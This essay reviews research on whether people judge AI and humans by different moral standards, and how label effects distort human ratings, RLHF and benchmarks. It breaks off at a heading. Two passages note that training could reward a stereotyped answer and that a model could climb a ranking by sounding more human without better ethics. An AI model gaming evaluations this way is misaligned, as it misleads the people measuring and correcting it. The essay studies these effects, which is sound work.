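In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), Kneer and Viehoff tested whether people apply different moral standards to AI and humans, using cases about allocating scarce resources, where the fairest procedure may not do the most good overall. According to Chen and Xie's summary, people more often said that an AI should choose fairness over total welfare than that a human should. This contradicts the idea that people want machines to be more utilitarian than humans.

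*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) gives an example of such a choice, although its experiments involved no AI. In one story, an emergency operator has a single ambulance and two accidents. At each accident, the driver will be paralyzed unless the ambulance arrives in time, but at one, a second person has a bruised ankle. Sending the ambulance there does slightly more good, while flipping a coin gives both drivers the same chance. About half of the participants chose the coin. When the second person stood to lose a finger instead, about 60 percent sent the ambulance to that accident, and about a third still preferred the coin.

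Opinion is more evenly divided here than in the mine story. According to Chen and Xie, Kneer and Viehoff think agent effects are unlikely to appear in standard sacrificial dilemmas, where most people already favor the utilitarian choice.

People may still hold humans and machines to different standards in some sacrificial dilemmas. Chen and Xie also cite Chu and Liu (2023), who used cases in which the victim's death is the means of saving the others. More participants thought that a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should. People may therefore want a machine to be less utilitarian than a human when it sends ambulances and more utilitarian when it must use one person to save several. They don't seem to want one set of "machine values" that they could state in advance.

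### The repairman, the robot and the engineers

Chen and Xie asked whether the difference in moral standards for people and machines depends on forgetting that people design machines. In August 2025, they gave 1,002 US adults one of four versions of the mine story. In three versions, participants judged a repairman at the switch, an advanced repair robot, or the same robot described as programmed by the company's engineers. The fourth group also read about the programmed robot but judged the engineers, answering whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train and whether they should.

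| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The four groups' answers differed more than chance would readily explain, with p-values of 0.034 for permissibility and 0.006 for "should". A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The next table compares the groups two at a time.

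| Comparison | Gap in "permissible" | p | Gap in "should" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot minus repairman | −0.1 | 0.988 | +5.6 | 0.143 |
| Programmed robot minus robot | −9.2 | 0.029 | −10.4 | 0.008 |
| Engineers minus robot | −8.1 | 0.053 | −13.4 | 0.001 |
| Programmed robot minus repairman | −9.3 | 0.027 | −4.8 | 0.233 |
| Engineers minus repairman | −8.2 | 0.050 | −7.8 | 0.058 |

Answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. This agrees with the thirteen studies that Malle and colleagues published in 2025, in which people held humans and robots to similar norms. But the norms may still differ. With about 250 people in each group, the true gap in "should" answers could be anywhere from about 2 points lower for the robot to 13 points higher.

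Mentioning the engineers made people significantly less willing to approve of the robot's sacrifice on both questions. Significantly fewer people said the engineers should program the sacrifice than said the plain robot should make it, but the difference in permissibility just missed significance. Chen and Xie treat the p-value of 0.050 as not significant, so the engineers did not differ significantly from the repairman on either question.

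Chen and Xie conclude that people judge designers by stricter, more rule-based norms than they apply to human actors or machines. Their data support the comparison with machines better than the one with human actors. After a strict correction for making ten comparisons, only the 13.4-point gap between the engineers and the plain robot would remain significant. Mentioning the engineers also changed only about one answer in ten, and at least 61 percent of every group still approved of the sacrifice.

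### Rules for the future and decisions handed to machines

This shift has at least two possible reasons. One is that an engineer who programs a robot to sacrifice one miner has time to think and is making a rule for every similar accident, whereas a repairman makes a single decision with no time to think. Chen and Xie's other explanation is that people object to letting a machine make such a decision at all, whatever it does.

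The participants' written reasons offer some support for both. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the reasons by theme and type. It classified 17 percent of the answers about the plain robot as rule-based, compared with 27 percent of those about the engineers. Objections to a robot making life-or-death decisions appeared in 8 percent of the answers about the plain robot and 12 percent of those about the programmed robot, but only 6 percent of those about the engineers. If people mainly objected to delegation, that objection should have been common in the answers about the engineers, who are the ones delegating. Chen and Xie treat these results as exploratory.

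The explanation based on rules has a problem too. If people dislike turning a sacrifice into a general rule, they should judge the engineers most harshly, because the engineers make the rule. But on permissibility, people rated the engineers and the programmed robot almost the same.

Another version of the story, in which the company has a rule telling its human repairmen to divert a train in such cases, could help separate the explanations. If people mainly dislike general rules for sacrificing someone, fewer should approve when the repairman follows the rule than when he decides for himself. If they mainly dislike delegation to machines, the rule should make little difference.

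### Three possible targets

Chen and Xie distinguish three targets that a developer could use when deciding how a model should behave:

- how a human ought to act in the situation
- how an AI system ought to act in the same situation
- how a designer ought to program an AI system to act in it

The norms for humans are the most familiar. People have argued about them for centuries, and courts and professions have worked out many of the details. But these norms may depend on facts about humans, such as how much they can know in an emergency or how fear affects them.

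Norms specifically for machines could take such differences into account, but someone would first have to work them out. Public opinion is a limited guide, because people may approve of what a robot does and then object when they learn that someone programmed it to do that.

It can be consistent to say that a robot should divert the train but that nobody should program it to. Similarly, a hospital may be glad that a nurse broke a safety rule in a rare emergency and still refuse to write the exception into its handbook, because other nurses would use it in the wrong cases. Someone judging the robot in the mine knows that the sacrifice works in this case, but a designer has to consider mistakes and misuse across all the situations in which the program will run.

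The designer's perspective is hard to avoid when judging chatbots, because their behavior depends largely on how developers train them. However, Chen and Xie did not specify in their story whether the engineers had given the robot an explicit instruction or trained it on data. A developer who trains a language model may never have considered the particular dilemma a user describes. People may judge that developer less strictly than an engineer who explicitly programmed a robot to kill one miner, but the experiment did not test this.

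### The case for one standard

The simplest argument for a single standard is that the victims suffer the same harm. The miner on the side rail dies whether a repairman or a robot turned the switch, and a patient who misses a treatment because of a biased decision loses as much when software made the decision. If moral rules exist to protect people, they should protect them equally from humans and machines.

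The same harm doesn't always create the same duty, even among humans. A lifeguard has to swim out to someone who is drowning, while a passerby who swims badly does not, though the drowning person stands to lose just as much in both cases. A parent may save their own child first, but not while on duty as a paramedic.

Someone who defends a single standard for people and machines can accept these examples. They show that role, skill and relationships matter, and a single standard can take account of these. For example, it can require anyone employed as a lifeguard to swim out, including a robot. The same standard then requires different things of agents in different positions. Chen and Xie allow for this when they note that their participants may have applied the same principles to different facts.

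This makes Kneer's phrase "otherwise identical situations" difficult to apply. If an agent's abilities and role are part of the situation, a robot and a repairman are rarely in identical situations, and many apparent forks are one standard applied to different cases. Otherwise, forks are common, but differences in ability or role explain some of them, as with the lifeguard and the passerby. The remaining dispute is whether being a machine matters once every other relevant difference is taken into account.

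A second argument for one standard is that people may judge machines differently because of false beliefs. In the life-support experiments, for example, people seemed to prefer the human doctor partly because they doubted the robot's competence. A standard that people would give up if they knew the facts is a poor basis for scoring a model.

But ignorance may not explain the norm judgments in the mine. Chen and Xie asked participants how much they knew about AI, how often they used it and what training they had. None of this reliably predicted their answers or changed the effect of mentioning the engineers. These were general questions about AI, though, and someone who uses chatbots every day can still be wrong about what a repair robot can see.

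Supporters of a single standard can also point out how easily the judgments change. Any reader could have worked out that somebody had programmed the advanced repair robot, yet stating this lowered approval by 9 or 10 points. If people's standard for machines depends on whether they are reminded of something they already know, an evaluator has no obvious way to choose the correct version of that standard.

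One reply is that a reminder can improve a judgment. People may not have thought about the engineers, and the answers they give after doing so may be the ones to trust. Wording also affects how people judge other people, and nobody concludes from this that there are no moral standards for humans. Still, unstable answers are a good reason not to base a separate standard on a single survey question.

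Differences in wording can also make it look as if people hold machines and humans to different standards. Chen and Xie asked participants how much several values mattered for judging human behavior and for judging AI. On a five-point scale, the value they called purity scored between 1.3 and 1.9 points higher for AI. But the question about humans was whether behavior "violates sacred standards", and the question about AI was whether people use it for purposes that violate human dignity. Someone can care more about human dignity than about sacred standards and still apply the same values to machines and people.

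### The case for separate standards

A program can make the same decision thousands of times, and this can change which decision is best. In the ambulance case, if half of human operators flipped a coin and the other half sent the ambulance to the accident with the bruised ankle, they would still rescue the driver in the other accident a quarter of the time. A program that always chose the slightly better outcome would never rescue that driver. This could explain why people want more fairness from an AI in allocation cases, although nobody seems to have tested it.

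Repetition also raises the risk of many errors at once. Suppose 1,000 operators each have an independent 5 percent chance of mishandling a certain kind of call. About 50 will get it wrong, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 100 will. Now suppose 1,000 stations use the same program, which has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes it mishandle every such call. The expected number of errors is still 50, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 stations will get it wrong. Someone who wants to avoid a disaster has reason to be more cautious with the program, even though it is just as accurate on average.

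Supporters of a single standard will answer that people make policies too. Hospitals write rules for who gets a scarce organ, and armies write rules of engagement. If a hospital told all its doctors to choose the slightly better outcome every time, the same drivers and patients would lose out. So the fair comparison for a program is a written policy that people follow, and one standard could cover both. This is a good reply, but it implies that comparing a model's answer with one person's decision on the spot may be a mistake.

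Machines also differ from people in what they can know and do. A robot may calculate the train's speed exactly where a repairman can only guess, which could justify expecting more of the robot. A chatbot is often in a worse position than a person. If someone asks which painkillers are dangerous in large amounts, a friend can see whether they are upset, and a pharmacist can ask for a prescription. A chatbot usually sees only text and can't verify much of it, so the right answer for it may be more cautious than the friend's. Again, a single standard could allow for this if it were based on what anyone with the same information should do.

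Another difference is that many moral permissions protect people's own lives and plans. The airline passenger who refused to swap seats was within their rights partly because they had their own comfort to protect. People may also keep most of their income, decline to donate a kidney and avoid risking their lives for strangers. If a machine has no interests, these permissions protect nothing, and it may have to help where a person could refuse.

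Some participants in *ValueCompass* (2024) reasoned similarly. They called values such as wealth, health, ambition and enjoying life irrelevant to AI because an AI is not human, and 28 of them said AI should remain subordinate to humans. But people disagree about whether machines could have interests. If a future AI did have interests, it would have some of the same permissions under this argument.

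People also seem to think that different roles suit machines and humans. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants accepted an AI more readily for enforcing moral rules than for making them. When asked to explain their answers, 35 percent mentioned an AI's lack of ulterior motives if the task was enforcing rules, compared with 18 percent if it was making them. Another common explanation was that moral decisions need human emotion or judgment, which 52 percent mentioned for making rules and 33 percent for enforcing them. If an AI should only enforce rules, an AI that makes an exception has exceeded its role, even when a human in charge would have been right to make the same exception.

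The last argument concerns accountability. An employer can ask a human official to justify a decision, a court can punish the official, and the official knows this in advance. People may reasonably give less freedom to an agent that faces none of these consequences. But this is mainly a reason to limit which decisions a machine makes, and it doesn't show that a decision was worse because a machine made it.

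Some people hope to end the dispute by building artificial moral agents that would share human values and choose to follow the same moral standards as humans. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers this unrealistic, because philosophers disagree about what consciousness is and even about whether current AI systems are agents. An agent that chose its own values also might not choose the same ones as people.

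People can hold a machine's behavior to a standard even if the machine isn't a moral agent. Inspectors apply safety standards to elevators without assuming that elevators care about their passengers. Likewise, an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot understood cruelty to say that it should not have given cruel advice.

Most of the good arguments for separate standards appeal to how often the agent repeats a decision, what it knows, what interests it has, or what its role is, rather than to its being a machine. An evaluator who wants to treat a model differently should therefore be able to name the fact that justifies it. The fact that the model is an AI is not enough, because a person in the same position might deserve the same treatment.

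### A developer's own standard

Anthropic, for example, answers these questions in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The standard is what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in Claude's position, adjusted for ways in which Claude differs from a person.

Some adjustments raise the standard. Under the constitution, Claude should be more honest than many people expect each other to be, and should not tell even white lies, such as saying you love a present you dislike. By this standard, the chatbot that praised the poor speech did something wrong, though a friend who gave the same praise might not have.

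Some standards for machines are different from those for people rather than higher. During the current period of AI development, Anthropic wants Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical aims when they conflict, because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. It admits that this can depart from what an exemplary human professional would do, but it does not think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, and it says society has not prepared for AI whistleblowers.

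The constitution also uses the argument about repetition. All copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set during training), so they tend to make the same mistakes. It therefore suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them, which a person answering one friend rarely needs to do.

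These reasons mostly concern scale, limited information and uncertainty about the model's values, so someone who believes in a single standard for people and machines could accept many of them. Some would weaken if researchers found reliable ways to check a model's values. But a standard isn't right just because a developer adopts it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a model that doesn't report its customers to the authorities, and people harmed by those customers might want a different rule.

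### Blame when the norm is shared

Even if a person and a machine should follow the same norm, it may not make sense to blame them in the same way. A three-year-old who bites someone breaks the same rule as an adult who does, and the bite hurts in either case. But people blame the child less, because the child understands less and has less self-control.

On one common view in philosophy, blame is partly a demand addressed to someone who can understand it and respond, perhaps by justifying what they did, apologizing or acting differently. A chatbot can write an apology, but whether it understands the words is disputed, and apologizing in one conversation usually doesn't change what the same model tells other users. The developer can change what the model tells them by retraining it, but retraining can correct a fault whether or not the model deserved blame for it.

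A norm for machines is useful even if a machine can't be blamed for breaking it. Developers can use it to decide what to build, and users can use it to decide what to complain about. The people who build or deploy the model can also be at fault for ignoring it. A company that releases a chatbot knowing that it gives dangerous medical advice is to blame even if the chatbot is not.

Sometimes there may be no suitable person to hold responsible either, as in Sparrow's responsibility gap. The engineers may have been careful and the user may have followed the instructions. Kneer refers to John Danaher's related idea of a retribution gap, in which people still want to punish someone for the harm. Punishing someone in such a case would be unjust, even if the desire to punish is natural. The opposite danger is that a careless company would benefit if the public directed its anger at the robot.

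Whether an excuse applies should also depend on the facts about each agent. A repairman who froze in terror has an excuse that a robot without feelings lacks, so it is fair to deny the robot that excuse. But if the robot didn't act because its camera failed, its excuse is as good as that of a repairman who was temporarily blinded, and refusing to accept it would be a double standard.

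## How the difference distorts ratings and rankings

An evaluator can choose a standard for a model, but raters may apply a different one. They may give lower scores to everything a machine writes or only to some kinds of answer, use the scale differently for machines, or answer a different question from the one on the form. Each of these habits distorts an evaluation in a different way, and a simple equation helps distinguish them.

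### A model of one rating

Suppose raters read answers to a sacrificial dilemma and score how ethical each answer is from 1 to 7. The score that one rater gives one answer has five parts:

rating = Q + λA + γAU + S + E

- Q is the quality of the text, meaning the average score it would get from raters who think a person wrote it. It reflects the raters' standard for people, which may not be the right standard.
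- λA is the change that applies to every answer the rater attributes to an AI. A is 1 if the rater thinks an AI wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so only the belief counts, even if it is wrong. A negative λ (lambda) is a penalty.
- γAU is the change that depends on what the answer recommends. U is +1 for a utilitarian answer and −1 for a rule-based one. A positive γ (gamma) raises utilitarian answers and lowers rule-based ones by the same amount, but only when A is 1.
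- S is the rater's severity, or how far this rater's scores usually fall above or below everyone else's.
- E is error, such as a slip or a passing mood.

In the vignette experiments, λ corresponds to the main effect of the agent and γ to the interaction between the agent and the choice.

### A ranking that reverses

In an invented example, raters who think a person wrote the answers give the utilitarian answer an average of 4.6 and the rule-based answer 5.0. Let λ be −0.3 and γ be 0.4.

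| Who raters think wrote the answers | Utilitarian answer | Rule-based answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| An AI | 4.6 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 4.7 | 5.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 4.3 |
| Change | +0.1 | −0.7 |

The rule-based answer loses 0.7 points although its wording is the same, and the utilitarian answer now ranks first. The general penalty, λ, doesn't cause this reversal because it lowers both ratings equally. The rule-based answer's lead shrinks by 2γ, so if the lead was 0.4, the order reverses whenever γ is above 0.2.

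If half of the raters suspect an AI, both answers average 4.65, and if more do, the utilitarian answer comes out ahead.

The reversal would also affect training. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people like. The judges normally know they are judging an AI, so the model would learn to give the utilitarian answer, which the same people like less when they think it comes from a person.

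The labeled ratings are the right ones to use if the developer wants to give people what they want from an AI and the raters would stand by their preference after thinking it over. But if that preference just comes from a picture of robots as cold calculators, using those ratings trains the model to fit a stereotype.

### Error and severity

Random error shrinks as the number of raters grows. If individual scores typically vary by about 1 point, the average of 100 independent raters will usually fall within 0.2 points of its long-run value, and the average of 10,000 within 0.02. The shifts λ and γ don't shrink, so a very large study could report the reversed ranking with great confidence.

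Differences in how strictly raters score can easily be as large as a penalty against machines. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts scored AI answers about mental health on a 5-point scale. The most lenient expert averaged 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. If the lenient expert had scored a set of human answers and the strict one an identical set of AI answers, the AI would have seemed about half a point worse. Having both experts score everything removes this bias if each is equally strict with all answers. They may not be, since the strictest expert also seemed to care more about cultural context, which would matter more for some answers than for others.

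People can also become stricter over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. The researchers used only models that had stayed the same. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17 percent, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters whom the researchers could follow over time.

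Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was flat in 2024, when most people voted. The equation predicts this pattern because a voter's severity applies equally to both answers, so it affects whether the voter considers either one good enough but not which one the voter chooses.

The votes covered all kinds of subjects, so they are weak evidence about ethics in particular. But the same problem could arise in a moral evaluation that compares new ratings of a model with two-year-old ratings of human answers.

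### A uniform penalty

If γ is zero, every answer that raters attribute to an AI loses the same number of points. If λ is −0.3, a model whose answers are 0.2 points better than people's will be rated 0.1 points lower. A model can also miss a fixed pass mark that the same answers would have met under a person's name. The ranking among models doesn't change, because they all lose 0.3 points.

This is the best supported of the four distortions. In Myers and Everett's first experiment, participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI advisers for other issues, and would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. *Me vs. the machine?* found a similar penalty for advice outside ethics. People rated text by ChatGPT as less effective and lower in quality when they knew its source than when they thought another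 online worker had written it.

The penalty may vary by subject, however. In Myers and Everett's experiment, the AI lost more trust in dilemmas where the death was a side effect of saving the others than in those where it was the means, after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. A test with many side-effect dilemmas would then make models look worse, compared with people, than a test with few.

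The penalty also leaves the ranking of models unchanged only if raters are equally sure that each one is an AI. Suppose raters aren't told the sources, and 90 percent of them recognize model X as an AI but only 40 percent recognize model Y. A penalty of 0.3 points then lowers X's average rating by 0.27 points and Y's by only 0.12. If X's answers are 0.1 points better, Y still rates 0.05 points higher. In such a test, a developer could raise a model's rank by making it sound more human, without improving its ethics.

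### A shift that depends on the answer

When γ isn't zero, models can change places in a ranking even if every rater knows that they are all AIs. Suppose one model always gives rule-based answers, another always gives utilitarian ones, and the scores are those in the invented example. The utilitarian model ranks first, but it would have ranked second if raters had judged both sets of answers as a person's. A third model that gives each kind of answer half the time loses only the general 0.3 points, because its gains and losses from γ cancel out.

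Chatbot Arena would not prevent this distortion. Its voters don't know which model wrote which answer, but they do know that both answers came from models. If people want different moral choices from an AI than from a person, their votes on moral questions will reflect what they want from an AI.

Experiments on machines' acts give some idea of how large the shift could be. In the lifeguard experiment where fault was equal, people rated the robot 0.49 points lower than the human for saving one person and 0.05 lower for saving two, on a 7-point scale. If U is +1 for saving two and −1 for saving one, then the penalty λ is −0.27 and the choice-specific shift γ is 0.22. The penalty is close to its invented value, and the shift is about half its invented value. A shift of 0.22 could reverse the order of two options only if their ratings started less than 0.44 points apart.

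Those participants judged a robot's actions, and a rater reading a chatbot's answer might react differently. The evidence on moral advice is mixed. In Myers and Everett's first experiment, the effect of the advice on trust did not differ reliably between human and AI advisers (p = 0.059). In their second, human advisers who recommended a killing were penalized more than AI advisers who did, which would make γ positive. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* found a stronger preference for humans as utilitarian advisers, which would make γ negative.

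The sign of γ matters. If γ were −0.4, the utilitarian answer would score 3.9 under the AI label and the rule-based one 5.1. The order would stay the same, but the gap would triple from 0.4 to 1.2. Researchers have shown that judgments of an act shift when a machine performs it, and that the shift depends on which choice the machine makes. But nobody can yet assume the size or direction of such shifts when raters score the ethics of AI-written answers.

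### "Good for a machine"

A rater may also use the same number to mean different things. An essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of Michelle Obama, who at 5 feet 11 inches is very tall for a woman, and Barack Obama, who at 6 feet 1 inch is tall, but not very tall, for a man. Someone who rated each of them from "short" to "very tall" could give her the higher score while knowing that he is taller.

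The psychologists Biernat and Manis studied this habit in the 1990s in research on shifting standards. According to their theory, people using a subjective scale judge members of a stereotyped group against what they expect of that group. When the scale has fixed units, such as inches, dollars or test scores, their answers reflect the stereotype instead. In one experiment, people called a female applicant for chief of staff more competent than an identical male applicant, but estimated that she had less skill. At a Wall Street law firm, supervisors wrote more favorable comments about junior women than junior men but gave the women lower numerical ratings, which counted toward promotion.

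People also make this adjustment when they interpret feedback. Biernat and Danaher (2011), in *Interpreting and reacting to feedback in stereotype-relevant performance domains*, gave 46 students the same lukewarm comments on a leadership task. Women and men found the comments equally negative, but women made lower guesses about the grade and prize money the evaluator would have given them, averaging 1.96 on a 5-point scale against 2.58 for men. The women also thought the evaluator had held them to a lower standard. This experiment had no group without feedback, but a second one on academic writing did. There, Black students took negative feedback to mean a worse grade than White students did.

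A rater who expects little of chatbots might give an answer 6 out of 7, meaning "very good for a machine", when the same answer would get 5 if a person had written it. The model would then score higher than the person, even though the rater thinks the two answers are equally good or would still rather ask the person. A rater who expects a lot of machines would make the opposite mistake. This can change the size of the gap between models and people, and even which of them scores higher. The ranking among models may stay the same if raters hold them all to the same expectations, but a rater could easily expect more of a famous model than of an unknown one.

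Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. As better models appeared, people seem to have raised their standard for AI in general, and so judged the unchanged models more harshly. The results are evidence that people grade AI against other AI, but not that they do so when they judge its ethics.

It is still an inference that shifting standards affect moral ratings. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but that both persuaded them equally in everyday dilemmas. The theory predicts this kind of mismatch between ratings and behavior. But a good argument can persuade people even if they don't trust the person making it, so participants may have meant the same thing by their trust ratings for both kinds of adviser.

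One result suggests that people don't judge machines entirely by a separate standard. In Laakasuo's uncanny valley research, participants rated a human's utilitarian decision as more moral than a robot's, although the human's decision fell further short of their expectations. If they had judged each agent only against expectations for its kind, they should have rated the human's decision lower.

### A question that raters don't accept

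The fourth distortion occurs when raters answer a different question about a machine than they would about a person. As with the robot in the mine, a rater may give a blame score of 0 only because they think machines can't deserve blame.

When some raters refuse to blame a machine at all, their scores can change how models rank against each other, as well as how they compare with people. Suppose that raters who think a model can deserve blame give model X 50 points out of 100 and model Y 40. Suppose also that 40 percent of raters refuse to blame X and give it 0, but only 10 percent do so for Y, perhaps because Y has a name and a friendly personality. The averages are then 30 for X and 36 for Y, so Y appears to deserve more blame even though it behaved better. Adding the same correction to every model's score would not fix the ranking, because the share of raters who refuse differs between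 models.

Researchers have shown this distortion in judgments of machines in stories, where up to about half of participants rejected the machine as a target of blame. Some researchers let participants say that a question doesn't fit. In *Embodied Digital Technologies*, for example, people rating pictures of robots on competence, sociability and morality could answer "does not apply to robots in general". Without this option, a rater who objects can only choose a number or leave the question blank.

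It is less clear how often this happens when people rate moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, cadets received utilitarian advice from a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot doubted that it understood morality, and some refused to give it credit even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." A low score from that cadet might reflect the cadet's view of computers rather than of the advice. But these written comments don't show how much such doubts would change an average rating.

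### One item and two labels

Whether equal scores mean the same thing for people and machines is a question of measurement invariance, which psychologists have studied for decades, usually by comparing two groups of people. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, uses a formal definition of it that Meredith published in 1993. In slightly simpler notation, it is

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

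Here X is the score, θ (theta) is the real level of whatever the test measures, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once θ is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the score. In a moral evaluation, θ could be how fair an answer really is, and the groups could be answers labeled as a person's and answers labeled as an AI's.

A rating form might include the item "This answer is fair to everyone affected", with agreement rated from 1 to 7. If the average rating X follows a straight line, then X = a + bθ, where θ is how fair the answer is. The intercept a moves the whole line up or down, and the slope b, which psychologists call a loading, determines how much the rating rises when the answer is fairer. The table uses invented numbers. For a person, a is 0 and b is 1. In the third column, a drops to −0.3, and in the last column, a is 2 and b is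 0.5.

| Real fairness of the answer | Person's label | AI label, lower intercept | AI label, flatter slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (2) | 2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Average (4) | 4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Good (6) | 6 | 5.7 | 5 |

Both AI columns show differential item functioning, which means that an item gives different scores to cases that are equal in what it is supposed to measure. With the lower intercept, the AI loses 0.3 points at every level, so the two lines are parallel. *Extending the PROMIS item bank* explains that this is the uniform kind, and that the lines cross in the non-uniform kind. With the flatter slope, the AI scores too high for a poor answer and too low for a good one, and an evaluator who compared only the averages would find no difference.

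The flatter slope resembles the earlier finding that people attribute both virtue and vice less strongly to an AI than to a human. César Hidalgo describes another change of slope in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. His team plotted wrongness against harm and intention and found that the surfaces for humans and machines were not parallel, so people were not simply favoring humans. The slope can also become steeper. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), differences between styles of advice were clearest when the advice was labeled as AI, possibly because the label made people read more carefully.

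*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of invariance, which allow different comparisons. Configural invariance requires that the same items measure the concept in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, so that a difference of one point means the same in each group. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need to compare averages. A uniform penalty on machines violates only scalar invariance. Refusing to blame a machine can violate configural invariance, and in that case, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, scores can't be compared across the groups at all.

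Invariance can also fail when the model answers a questionnaire itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes research by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a human personality test to three language models. The models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, even when two statements had opposite meanings, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. On a moral questionnaire, a model that does this could appear to hold a value and then appear to reject it when the question is reversed.

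Researchers already look for differential item functioning in AI benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated test questions with their English versions. On average, 48 percent of the items tested from a set of math problems and 32 percent of those from a broad knowledge test functioned differently in translation.

The same method would catch some of the distortions in moral ratings but miss the most common one, a uniform penalty across all items. To test one item, researchers usually match cases by their scores on the other items. If an AI label takes 0.3 points off every item, it lowers the matching scores too, so the penalty looks like a real difference in quality. To detect it, researchers need to compare ratings of the same text under different labels.

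### The validity of AI benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and recommended that designers "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". They were mostly thinking of extra demands on the model, such as a difficult answer format that lowers its score in a reasoning test. A label effect breaks the same rule because the score then depends on who the rater thinks wrote the answer.

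Only 13 percent of the benchmarks used human ratings, even in part, so most avoid the distortions described here, though not necessarily other effects of holding people and machines to different standards. About 32 percent compared models with a human baseline. A uniform penalty is a risk in benchmarks that do both, by having people rate models and humans.

Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Using them more often would show whether random error could explain a gap between two scores, but not whether most raters' scores had shifted in the same direction. Bean and colleagues also ask designers to describe their raters' demographics and reduce demographic bias. Their checklist doesn't cover what the raters knew or believed about the source of the answers, which designers would also need to report.

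Defining what a test measures is harder in ethics than in arithmetic. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often measure concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. If raters know that the answers they are scoring come from an AI, the test's designer therefore needs to say whether the test is meant to measure how ethical the answers are or how acceptable people find them coming from an AI.

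## Rating moral answers with and without knowing the source

If raters mark down answers because they think a machine wrote them, the obvious remedy is to hide the source. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a test that does this. They adapted the Turing test, which a computer passes if judges can't tell its replies from a person's. In their moral Turing test, the judges try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a human's.

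A machine could fail this test by being better than people, since that would also reveal it as a machine. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version. The judges see what a human and a machine said or did, with nothing to identify either, and decide which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if they don't pick it more often than the human.

Allen and colleagues worried that this standard might be too low. People often fall short of their own ideals, and they may expect more of a machine than of each other. A blind test can't measure that higher expectation, because the judges don't know which answers came from the machine.

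### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with GPT-4. 68 students in an introductory philosophy course explained why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Half of the acts were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers then chose one of the best student answers for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

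A sample of 299 US adults, chosen to resemble the general population, completed the survey, and 286 passed the attention checks. They read the pairs without any mention of AI. For each of ten qualities, they picked the better answer or said they had no preference. The table shows the number of pairs, out of ten, in which a participant favored GPT-4 minus the number in which they favored the student, averaged across participants.

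| Quality | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.0 |
| Rational | 2.4 |
| Participant agrees with it | 2.1 |
| Trustworthy | 1.5 |
| Virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fair | 1.1 |
| Compassionate | 0.0 |

A lead of 2 could mean that someone preferred GPT-4 in five pairs and the student in three, with no preference in the other two. Over all ten qualities, Aharoni and colleagues report an effect size of r = 0.64, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.5 large. But the lead was much bigger for intelligence than for virtue, and there was none for compassion. Few people think armed robbery is acceptable, so for acts like that, participants were mostly comparing explanations rather than verdicts.

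The participants were blind to the source. When the researchers asked who had written the answers, 153 people said undergraduates and seven said AI. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked which one. Participants identified it correctly about 71 percent of the time, with accuracy ranging from 58 percent for answers about arson to 82 percent for answers about trying on a shirt in a store.

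GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized its answers by their quality. About 70 percent of participants said they noticed differences in word choice, and the same share mentioned length, which would be a simpler explanation. But they said this only after learning that a chatbot was involved, and people are not always right about how they reached a guess.

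Nobody rated the answers again after learning the source, so the experiment doesn't measure how much knowing the source changes the ratings. It does show that people can judge a machine's moral reasoning quite favorably when they don't know it came from a machine, even though the same participants said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice.

### The objection about style

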